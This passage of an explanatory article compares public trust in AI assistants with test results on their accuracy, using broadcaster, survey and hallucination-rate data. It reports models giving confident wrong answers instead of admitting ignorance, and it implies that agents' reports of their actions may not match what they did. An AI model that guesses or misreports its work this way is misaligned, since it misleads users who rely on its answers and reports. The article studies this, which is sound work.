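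The test may also have been harder on the assistants than ordinary use. Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which gave the assistant an extra way to fail. The raters worked for news organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers, although their detailed examples make it hard to dismiss the errors as bias. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one, which suggests that the assistants were improving quickly. Current models are more than a year newer than those tested.

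The audience survey gives better evidence of how ready people are to check AI content. Ipsos timed responses to identify what people "instinctively" agreed with. By this measure, 64% agreed that it is important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38% agreed that they would question the information in an AI summary. A participant in one of the study's discussion groups said that "most of us skim and don't notice small errors".

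After people learned that AI summaries may contain mistakes, the share who instinctively disagreed that they trust AI to summarise news for them rose by 11 percentage points. Information about errors also lowered trust among Jones and colleagues' students, but few people who read a summary at home are told what is wrong with it.

### Do people trust the better assistants?

A better test of calibration is whether people trust the more accurate assistants more. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) allows a rough comparison. Its survey covered about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025, just after the broadcasters had collected the assistants' answers.

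| Assistant | People who trust it | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini | 18% | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 12% | 37% | 15% |

Gemini was more widely trusted than Copilot but had about twice as many answers with significant problems. Perplexity did best in the test, with problems in 30% of its answers, but the Reuters Institute found that much of the public had barely heard of it. People can't say they trust an assistant they don't know, so the trust percentages partly measure how well known each assistant is.

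The comparison has other weaknesses. People rated their general trust in each assistant, while the test covered only news. Gemini's poor result came mostly from its sourcing, and a user who never opens the links may not notice that they lead to the wrong page. Only three of the six countries in the survey were also in the test. There is no sign in the data that people put more trust in the assistants with better news answers, but four assistants are too few to establish a pattern.

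More recent rankings also depend on the question and on how well people know each brand. From February to July 2026, YouGov asked Americans who had recently used generative AI which tools provide "accurate or inaccurate information". Each tool's score was the share who chose "accurate" minus the share who chose "inaccurate". ChatGPT scored 30, Gemini 25, and Claude and Copilot 14 each. But only 59% had heard of Claude, compared with 94% for ChatGPT. Among people who knew each brand, Claude scored 24 and ChatGPT about 32, so differences in awareness account for about half of the gap.

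Morning Consult's question about doing "the right thing" produced a different order. Gemini scored 23, Copilot 21, OpenAI about 9, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, about 8. Copilot ranked near the top on conduct but well behind ChatGPT and Gemini on accuracy. Different people answered the two surveys, so the results can't show that anyone considers Copilot well-meaning but inaccurate.

### How often models guess

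Tests of the newest models measure something that none of these surveys asks about. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, from a company that tests AI models, has 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. A model can answer or decline to answer. The company calculates a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't get the question right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

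Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. In October 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, which doesn't mean that 59% of all the model's answers were wrong.

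A model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate (1%). A model that answered 10 of 100 questions correctly, got one wrong and declined the other 89 would have a rate of about 1%, but it would be of little use.

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in those results, answering 67% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, was 43. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 24% wrong and declined to answer about 9%. Of the 33% it didn't get right, it would then have given a wrong answer instead of declining about 73% of the time (24/33), which is its hallucination rate.

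Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A quiz player loses nothing by guessing and should choose the model with more right answers. A traveller who asks whether a stopover requires a visa may prefer a model that says it doesn't know over one that guesses, because they can then ask the embassy. The rate is also a closer measure of honesty than accuracy is, since it reflects whether a model admits when it doesn't know, although some wrong answers are honest mistakes.

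No published trust ranking can be matched with these figures. YouGov's data end in July 2026, before Google released Gemini 4, and its respondents rated brands rather than particular models. The two Gemini 4 models have different rates, so a single rating of "Gemini" couldn't match both. It would be useful to ask users of a particular model how often it admits that it doesn't know something, and compare their answers with the model's test results.

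### Why averages can't show calibration

Even if a survey and a test are perfectly matched, comparing average confidence with average accuracy can make users look well calibrated when they are not. Suppose half of a country uses an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and the other half uses one that is right 55% of the time, so that the answers people receive are right 75% of the time overall. If each group's confidence matches its own assistant's accuracy, average confidence is also 75%. But the average is still 75% if users of the better assistant are 55% confident and users of the worse one are 95% confident, even though everyone's confidence is then off by 40 percentage points.

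Large differences between countries show that opinions depend on more than an assistant's performance. On Morning Consult's question about doing the right thing, ChatGPT scored 80 in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Any difference in the quality of its answers between languages can't explain the 15-point gap between the United States and Canada, since both are mostly English-speaking. People in different countries may use it for different tasks, have different alternatives or differ in how readily they express trust in any company. The scores aren't evidence of which country's opinion is most accurate.

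Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. The share of Americans who said they didn't trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026, according to Laughlin, while AI models improved. People may have become unfairly suspicious, or they may have trusted AI too much to begin with. Chatbot use also rose, from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Some people use chatbots they distrust, for reasons such as convenience, but the growing distrust could also have come mainly from people who don't use them.

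Steyvers and colleagues avoided these problems by recording people's confidence in individual answers, but they chose the questions themselves. A polling company could instead ask a representative group of users to share some of their recent conversations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Experts would then check the answers. For agents, the experts could compare the reports that users believed with airline bookings, sent emails or files on the computer.
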